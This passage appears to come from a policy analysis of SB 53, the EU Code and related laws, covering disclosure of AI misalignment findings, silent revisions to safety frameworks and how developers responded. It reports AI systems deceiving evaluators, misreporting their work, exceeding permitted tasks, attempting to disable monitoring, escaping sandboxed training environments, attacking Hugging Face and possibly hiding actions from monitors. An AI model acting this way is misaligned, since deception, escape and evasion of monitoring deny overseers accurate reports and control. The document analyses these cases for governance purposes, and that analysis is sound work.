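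With so few companies, a single one can change the result. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap falls to about 4 points. Without AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66, it rises to about 19. The 11.2-point gap therefore reflects which companies had signed by late 2025 and does not estimate the effect of signing. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code, which makes his team's modest view of its early effect more credible.

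### Misalignment in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing misalignment tests before SB 53 took effect. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and for models from Google, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's documentation included tests for deception and for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also covered red-teaming by several outside organizations, which tried to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documentation included investigations of reward hacking, tests of the risks from models acting as agents, and studies of the model's internal workings.

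Those two companies were unusual. In the same study's sample of 100 model cards, more than 90% had the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. These counts show how far many developers were from covering the same topics, though not how well any company tested.

Developers also named outside testers and published failure rates before the law. Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI and Anthropic with naming the outside evaluators of o3 and Claude 4, their flagship models in May 2025. OpenAI had already published a failure rate for o1. A 2026 system card with all these features would therefore continue an existing practice.

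| Feature | OpenAI before SB 53 applied | Anthropic before SB 53 applied |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment tests | Deception and sycophancy, for GPT-5 | Reward hacking and agentic risks, for Claude 4.5 |
| Outside evaluators named | Yes, for o3 | Yes, for Claude 4 |
| Example of a failure rate | 5% of o1 runs, attempts to disable monitoring | None in these studies |

The change since January 2026 is harder to measure because the Index and *AI Transparency Atlas* both came out in December 2025, and the main study of documents published since then leaves out system cards. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's monitorability goes beyond the results of a deception test, but the company's researchers were already studying the problem by mid-2025. One disclosure cannot show whether SB 53 made OpenAI more willing to publish what it found.

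More uniform system cards would still leave open whether a model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot rule them out, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Tests of a model's internal activity might help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such tests caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But outside evaluators rarely have the access needed to run these tests.

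They wrote a position paper and accept that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability. Their argument applies mainly to reassuring results. A reported failure is good evidence of misbehaviour, but a clean score for deception is weaker evidence that the model is honest, even in a standard format.

### Shared subjects and uneven detail

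The companies' safety frameworks show the clearest effect of the rules. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. In March 2026, Anthropic added risk levels for harmful manipulation, so the framework then covered the same four subjects as the EU Code.

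OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May and named both SB 53 and the Code as laws or standards it was addressing. The framework has risk tiers for the same four subjects, and sections on "critical safety incidents", which is California's term, and "systemic risk acceptance", which is the Code's. Google had added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Wan and colleagues treated that as evidence that the Code was already affecting what companies wrote.

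Documents that companies must publish and follow now cover loss of control, which is progress on misalignment. But two companies can both cover it and still set very different thresholds.

California's experience with another disclosure law suggests that uneven detail may persist. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents, but in varying detail. OpenAI's was short and general, and Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, so a reader would have struggled to compare the three companies' data.

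Other documentation remained uneven well into 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related words in model cards and found that the developer's identity explained the differences better than a model's popularity or technical features. Meta and Google used more of these words, and the Chinese developer Qwen used fewer. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but no test method or observed failure. Word counts are a crude measure because a long disclaimer can score well, and many of these models fall outside the new laws. The study is therefore better evidence that documentation still varies than that SB 53 has failed to reduce the variation.

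Reports on internal use are at an even earlier stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) leaves how to standardize them, perhaps with templates, to future work. It suggests that companies could produce public versions with little extra work by redacting the confidential summaries they already prepare for the states. These versions would give outsiders their first regular view of misbehaviour during internal use, if the companies had assessed it.

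### Changes that companies did not list

A framework is only useful as a standard if readers can tell when a company changes it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they can by collecting the public safety frameworks of 12 developers and tracing 12 revisions by seven of them. Each of the dataset's 710 entries followed one commitment from an old version to a new one or recorded a commitment the company added. Zhu called a change material if it affected the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

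Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In 64% of them, the company did not say that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction (Zhu's strict measure). In 30%, it did not mention even the general class of commitment (the lenient measure).

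Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening in some form, but they tended to describe the weakening less precisely. Zhu does not claim that they meant to conceal anything.

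In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, replacing a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. This matters for misalignment because outside testers may catch what a company misses. The twelve items in the changelog did not include this change.

SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but the justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted the example "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An explanation that general would probably meet California's requirement today. The EU Code calls for somewhat more, a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed, though Zhu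 thinks a general description would satisfy that too.

Zhu also divided the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes not identified, strict | 60% of 153 | 67% of 239 |
| Material changes not identified, lenient | 23% of 153 | 35% of 239 |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% of 144 | 72% of 162 |

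The top two rows compare three revisions with five, and the bottom row compares six with six. With so few cases, the higher rates after January could easily reflect which companies happened to revise their frameworks. The later group also includes Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. There is no sign in these figures that the duty to justify changes has made those changes easier to follow, but a small improvement could go undetected in such a mixed group.

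xAI's most recent revision raises a more direct legal question. In June 2026, it made 44 material changes to its commitments, by Zhu's count, and Zhu found no published account of them. If they amounted to a material modification of the framework, California law required a justification. The legislature did not define "material modification", and Zhu's test applies to single commitments, so the count does not establish a violation.

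Zhu's method has weaknesses. A Claude model did the first round of coding, including for Anthropic's policies. Zhu reviewed the doubtful entries, but the only other coders were also language models. The coders agreed well on which changes were material and less well on whether a company had announced them. On a test sample, two other Claude models put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the general result is more reliable than the exact percentage. The rate falls to 49% when Zhu groups the changes by section.

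The danger for misalignment findings is that a company could narrow its later disclosures by narrowing its framework. If it drops a promised test, its next transparency report may also omit the result. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with all edits marked, would meet much of that requirement. Anthropic published one with version 3.1 of its main safety policy. The redline marked all five material changes, including two that the changelog and version history had not fully identified.

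### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 could also lead companies to make weaker promises. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less, use vaguer words, or keep its ambitious promises in another document.

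Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their compliance documents separate from their broader safety frameworks. Anthropic describes its compliance framework as meeting SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, even where the policy "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements, and the company's compliance document applies the relevant parts of that framework.

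This arrangement has an innocent explanation. Regulators want particular subjects covered in a particular form, and a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a penalty each time it changes one. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies might stop making them. But the arrangement also lets a company win public trust with one document while accepting liability mainly for another. The voluntary promises might be enforceable too, depending on how the company worded both documents and how a court read them.

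Microsoft is the clearest example of a company citing regulation when it weakened a commitment. It had committed to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU Code both call for a review at least once a year. The change is minor because Microsoft can still hold these discussions more often, but a legal minimum has replaced a stricter voluntary one.

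xAI's June revision is closer to misalignment. Its previous framework allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test of honesty. This was a lenient threshold, since a model could lie in almost half the cases and pass, but outsiders could check it. The new framework replaced it with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk and includes a margin of security. That wording closely resembles the EU Code, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. xAI may have more specific criteria that it does not publish, and it gave no reason for the change. On the public text, however, its framework became more standard and less informative at the same time.

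Other evidence points the opposite way. Meta's April 2026 revision contained 57 new commitments, more than any other revision in Zhu's study. It also changed the company's response to a model with high catastrophic risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which the changelog disclosed. Across the companies, the share of changes that weakened existing commitments was slightly lower after SB 53 took effect than before. That share would probably have risen if binding frameworks were causing a general retreat, unless companies had already weakened their commitments in anticipation of the law. Zhu's count also weights trivial and major changes equally, so it could understate the effect of a few important losses.

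### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

The most important promise dropped after SB 53 took effect was Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause when it adopted version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

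The previous version said Anthropic "will pause training" of sufficiently capable models until it had the required security. Under the new version, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay the model as needed. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

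Anthropic's stated reason was that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult but still achievable in the current environment. It distinguished what one company could do alone from risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. A defender could add that if Anthropic paused while less careful rivals continued, the world might be no safer. A critic could reply that a pledge that lapses when rivals catch up offers the least protection when commercial pressure is strongest and a company is most tempted to release a model despite a worrying finding.

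The old pledge depended mainly on a model's capabilities and the safeguards they required, so it might not have covered a model that deceived its developer but whose capabilities fell below the relevant threshold. The new test requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It could apply more directly to such a model, but only while Anthropic is ahead.

Version 3.0 loosened a promise to act, but it also increased what Anthropic promised to disclose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on publishing regular Risk Reports and having them externally reviewed, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap. New York's legislators had made a similar exchange when they dropped their ban on releasing dangerous models, but the similarity does not mean that one caused the other.

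Two months before the revision, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Its announcement of the revision explained at length the decision to abandon the pause pledge, but Zhu found that it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes and did not mention 27 at all, even by class. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published no redline for this version, the largest revision of the policy that Zhu traced.

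Anthropic had also revised its compliance framework three times by July 2026, twice changing a threshold in the category that covers sabotage and loss of control. It said the July revision aligned the framework, which is legally binding, with its latest scaling policy, which is voluntary. A changelog lists the revisions, but Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website when Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check the list against them.

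No public evidence shows that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop the pledge. The company's reasons concerned competitors and what it could achieve alone, and the new wording fits those reasons because it depends on Anthropic's lead. Anthropic had also begun weakening the pledge in October 2024, almost a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, when it replaced a broad commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not immediately provide certain safeguards.

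Its rivals had made similar changes before the law existed. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the company to consider how much a model added to the risk that competitors' models already posed.

The separate compliance framework makes a legal motive even less likely. Anthropic had already told the public that the scaling policy was voluntary, so cutting the pledge from it would have done little to reduce the company's exposure under SB 53. Its lawyers might plausibly have worried that a court would treat the two documents as one, or that an unrealistic pledge could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic has not given either concern as a reason for the cut.

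## What developers did after a finding, and whether the rules played a part

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times found unreleased models misbehaving. In response, they retrained one model, stopped some training and testing, and gave up a planned release. These decisions are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a duty to report makes a developer more likely to act, but there are only a few of them, and in each the duty was at most one of several pressures.

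### The Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and disclosed in its system card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an earlier version, either publicly or inside the company. Apollo tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals of their own. It had examined a snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training was complete. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied.

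Anthropic linked much of the behaviour to the snapshot's general tendency to follow harmful instructions. It changed the model later in training and reported in the system card that the behaviour had fallen to an acceptable level.

No reporting law applied yet. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 four months later, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August. Anthropic had promised in its own policy to publish key information about its evaluations, so it had a reason to disclose the advice, but no regulator could have punished it for omitting it.

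The case is good evidence that a developer can act on a finding and disclose it without a mandate. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution and had invited Apollo to test the model. Anthropic also decided for itself that its fix was good enough, since Apollo's advice concerned a version that was never released.

SB 53 might not have added much. Apollo had designed its tests to draw out deception, so the result would have been excluded from incident reporting. Anthropic could also have left it out of the transparency report if the tests were not part of its catastrophic-risk assessment. Under the EU Code, Anthropic would have had to explain to the AI Office why it considered the final model's risks acceptable.

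### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

After OpenAI linked its agents to the July break-in at Hugging Face, it immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

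OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success, until 28 August. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls. In an August post, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", a claim that outsiders cannot check.

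A second finding concerned GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Beyond Astra's capabilities, OpenAI was also worried about what such a model might do unprompted, and chief executive Sam Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

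OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient, and began releasing it two days later. It based this decision partly on a new test modelled on the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be true, but a decision to release can depend on which test a company considers more important.

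Neither state's law required any of these pauses. The EU Code came closer, because it requires signatories to find the risks acceptable before proceeding. SB 53 may also have bound OpenAI to its own promises, because the company says its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards during development for a model at the critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cites the Preparedness Framework several times but does not name any law. This is only slight evidence that the law had no influence, because a company has little reason to credit a statute when explaining its caution to the public.

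### Anthropic's halted tests

Anthropic announced narrower measures after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Axios, Anthropic had accidentally given the models internet access in those tests, so they had not broken out of a closed environment.

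About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two positions are compatible because a company can suspend certain tests and training environments while it continues to develop the model. But anyone counting pauses would have to decide whether to include this suspension.

Anthropic probably did not have to file an incident report with California, because a model that uses internet access it was given by mistake has not clearly deceived its developer, and no injuries were reported. The European reporting duty was more likely to apply if the breaches were serious. Anthropic presented the halts as security and alignment work, and there is no public sign that a filing prompted them.

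Halting an evaluation removes the danger of the test, but unlike retraining a model, it also reduces what the company learns about the model while the halt lasts. A rule that only requires companies to report what they have already found can't make up for the missing information.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in how its environment handled internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, Mint reports. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

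After a short pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had first tasked teams of agents with breaking out of their environments and fixed the flaws they found. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

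If OpenAI thought the September episode was reportable in California, it had until about 5 October to file. But it could have argued, as with the GitHub post, that getting around a restriction is not deception.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest 2026 case of a misalignment finding affecting a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

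Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. Jain also said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorized. Withholding the model therefore meant giving up a commercial benefit, which makes the decision more significant than it would be for a model that was worse in every respect.

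### A shelved model leaves no public report

OpenAI never deployed GPT-6.1 Astra, so it owed neither an SB 53 transparency report nor a Model Report to the AI Office. An incident report was also unlikely because the deception category is narrow. The quarterly summary to Cal OES may have covered the model, but only if OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally.

For GPT-6 Astra, which it released, OpenAI published *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced a new set of alignment evaluations. For GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld, the main public account is what Jain told a newspaper. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the names of the tests or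 the failure rates, outsiders can't judge whether the withheld model was dangerous or only slightly disappointing.

OpenAI could also have said nothing. When a company quietly drops a model after a bad result, outsiders can't tell it from a company that never planned to release one. If the rules make companies withhold more models, much of that effect will be hidden from outsiders.

### Six explanations

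At least six things could explain the decisions of 2026.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Companies act after publicity and do less about problems only they know of | Well for OpenAI's first pause, poorly for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Security | Work stops where models can reach tools or networks, and resumes after repairs | Very well for the training pauses, less well for GPT-6.1 Astra |
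| Liability | Companies act after harm to outsiders or a legal threat, and guard their records | Plausible throughout, but the timing is inconclusive |
| Commercial reputation | Companies hold back products that would let customers down | Best for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Company policy | Decisions follow thresholds that the company set in advance | Well for GPT-6 Astra, unclear for the others |
| Reporting law | Decisions follow legal dates, definitions and filings, and differ where the law does not apply | No public sign, though little of this would be public |

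The public evidence can distinguish between some of these explanations. Publicity alone can't explain what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and no outsider had exposed it. OpenAI might have expected customers to notice after launch that the model misreported its work, but that would make commercial reputation the explanation.

Security concerns best explain the form of the training pauses. OpenAI stopped the work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and resumed it after strengthening the barriers. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities. But we can't infer the motive from the form of the pauses, because a company worried about lawsuits would make the same repairs.

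It is hard to tell whether concern about liability influenced OpenAI's decisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, after OpenAI had begun its first pauses. He issued a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). That was just after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither the investigation nor the subpoena can have prompted the decision that came before it. But OpenAI's lawyers could have seen the legal risk without a subpoena. Its agents had broken into another company, and 15 states had joined a coalition demanding transparency in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt OpenAI's frontier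 work unless a third party oversaw it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.

This legal pressure mostly came from outside the reporting rules. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. No court has ruled on those claims, but they amount to a duty to act under general law that would exist without SB 53.

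When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he also signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a *Politico* report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that committee had a say in the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the law may well have influenced it, but through an agreement specific to OpenAI rather than through transparency rules.

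Commercial motives could both encourage and discourage a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a delay could cost them revenue, while another incident could frighten investors. A company could also have paused to keep its employees, whatever it thought of regulators or customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause, after several senior safety staff had already left.

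The influence of company policy is hardest to separate from that of reporting law, because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable. If OpenAI held Astra back because its framework required it, the company was following its own policy and, probably, the law. Only someone inside the company could say whether the possible penalty affected the decision. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may have been adjusting the policy to fit decisions it had already made.

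### Comparing years and companies

Big public slowdowns seem to have become more common since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the models have also become much more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested in August that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public example of a lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, and GPT-6.1 Astra followed the next month. OpenAI had never rated a model critical before, and no earlier OpenAI agents are known to have attacked another company on that scale.

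If reporting rules make companies more open, the public will hear about more pauses even if companies pause no more often than before. A rise in publicized pauses could therefore mean either that the rules led companies to pause more often or only that companies disclosed more of their pauses.

Comparing signatories of the EU Code with other developers also wouldn't show whether the rules affected what developers did. Companies chose whether to sign, and the binding laws cover many non-signatories too, so the comparison would measure the effect of signing rather than the effect of the rules. There are also very few cases to compare. Meta, which did not sign, also publicized incidents in which its agents acted without authorization, according to Mission Local.

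OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and were both subject to SB 53. In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. The rules left room for opposite conclusions, but this does not prove that they had no effect, because the companies' models and incidents differed.

A more useful comparison is between OpenAI's responses in May and late July. The company carried on despite the early warnings and made its major changes only after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 was in force throughout, so the law cannot explain the change. By late July, the problem was much more serious, there was a victim, and the public was paying attention, any of which could explain it. This comparison is also limited because the leaders who acted in July may not have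 known what some staff had seen in May.

### How the rules could have mattered

The case that the rules played a part starts with GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had released it in Europe, the company would have had to write a detailed justification for the AI Office of why the loss-of-control risk was acceptable in a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor. In California, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of any relevant catastrophic-risk assessment, and the ban on misleading statements would have limited how reassuring the company could be. OpenAI could avoid these duties by shelving the model, so a reporting duty might change a developer's decision without producing a report.

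The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI let its head of safety systems describe the model's faults to a national newspaper. It probably would not have done so if it had shelved the model mainly to avoid describing them. But the company could still have preferred a short interview to a formal document that a regulator might use against it.

The rules could also change arguments inside a company. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch has a stronger case if she can cite a binding framework than if she can only appeal to a colleague's judgment. SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers, which makes a bad result harder to hide. Executives who know they must file an assessment may ask for the tests earlier, when fixing a model is cheaper. Outsiders would see only a model that launched a month later than planned, or one that launched on time with fewer faults.

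That account is plausible, and OpenAI had published its legal compliance framework in late May, weeks before the attack. But so far nothing beyond its plausibility supports it. Evidence would be in meeting minutes, legal advice and draft filings, some of which could come out in California's lawsuit. The state alleges, though, that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

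The argument that the rules had no effect needs fewer assumptions. Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 before any of the rules applied. SB 53 did apply when OpenAI received the warnings of May 2026, but OpenAI carried on, and then stopped after an attack that the state's agency considered outside its reporting rule. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during development, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought SB 53 already required the monitoring it was building. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) raises the possibility that the request was also self-interested, because a company that has already paid for such monitoring gains if smaller rivals have to pay for it too.

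The attack explains the July and August pauses much better than any duty to report does. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear because quality, reputation and law were all reasons for the same decision, but no public evidence points to law in particular.

Even the timing of disclosures does not closely match when the rules took effect. AI companies often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect and two months after the break-in, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. It promised to lean towards disclosure even when unsure that an incident was significant, which is more than California law requires.

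## Who checks the reports and what a breach costs

A developer that breaks SB 53 pays a penalty only if California's attorney general learns of the breach, sues and wins. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four breaches a large developer can be penalized for: failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement that the act bans, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue under this section, so the victim of an attack by a developer's model would have to sue under some other law.

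### Fines against revenue

California's penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these maximums with the revenue of two invented developers, one at the state laws' $500 million threshold and one much larger.

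| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million a year | Share of $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, later violations: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or slightly more | 3%, or $600 million |

The larger developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California's bill originally set the maximum penalty at $10 million, and legislators cut it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Even the original figure would have been 0.05% of the larger developer's revenue.

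Penalties could add up, since a company that fails to report an incident and then publishes a misleading system card has probably committed two violations. It is unclear from the penalty section whether a late report counts as one violation or as one for each day. New York sets a daily fine for only one breach. Morrison Foerster notes that the state's new office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement, which comes to $365,000 over a full year.

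The maximum European fine for a breach also applies to a company that ignores a formal request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model. A large developer has little to fear from the state fines alone, but it could lose customers and investors if a court found that it had misled people about catastrophic risk.

### How anyone would find out

Suppose the company with the log-deleting model wrongly decides that the episode was not a critical safety incident. Cal OES then has no report to review, and SB 53 doesn't set up any inspections. Members of the public can also report incidents. That could help when a model attacks an outsider such as Hugging Face, but no outsider would know about log entries missing from a company's own servers.

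A late report would be hard to spot even after it arrived. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the report only has to give the date the incident happened. If a company reports in October on something that happened in July, the required contents would not show whether it found out in July or a week before reporting. New York requires the same contents, although its 72-hour deadline also depends on what the company knew and when.

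False statements are easier to catch when they contradict something the company has published than when they contradict only its private records, which somebody must first obtain. In California, that job falls mainly to the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who can subpoena documents. He told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). But an attorney general generally issues a subpoena after already suspecting a breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects SB 53's enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and worries that it will reach only "fairly egregious cases".

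New York's office, DIGIT, will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see who has not filed. It has no similar check for missing incident reports. It could use its rulemaking power to require more detail, including the date of discovery, but the state's attorney general would still have to go to court over a false or missing report.

The AI Office gets more information, because a signatory's Model Report contains the test results behind its conclusions. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents and evaluate models. An official who reads that a model passed its tests for deception can ask for the transcripts. But if the company left the log deletions out of its report, the official would have to guess that something was missing before asking about it.

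Even an honest, punctual report may be of little use if the evidence is gone. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. This gap is serious for misalignment, because the best evidence is usually a record of what the model wrote and did. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on such records. A company that routinely deletes them after a month might have nothing left when a regulator asks. SB 53's requirement to keep redacted text for five years would rarely help, because most logs and transcripts never appear in published documents.

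On 3 August, after the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve eleven categories of material. These included records of earlier intrusions, employees' complaints about safeguards, and notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for destroying evidence if the matter went to court, and told it to stop its advanced hacking evaluations until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy law. None of the 15 states had a frontier AI reporting law like California's.

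### Which employees SB 53 protects

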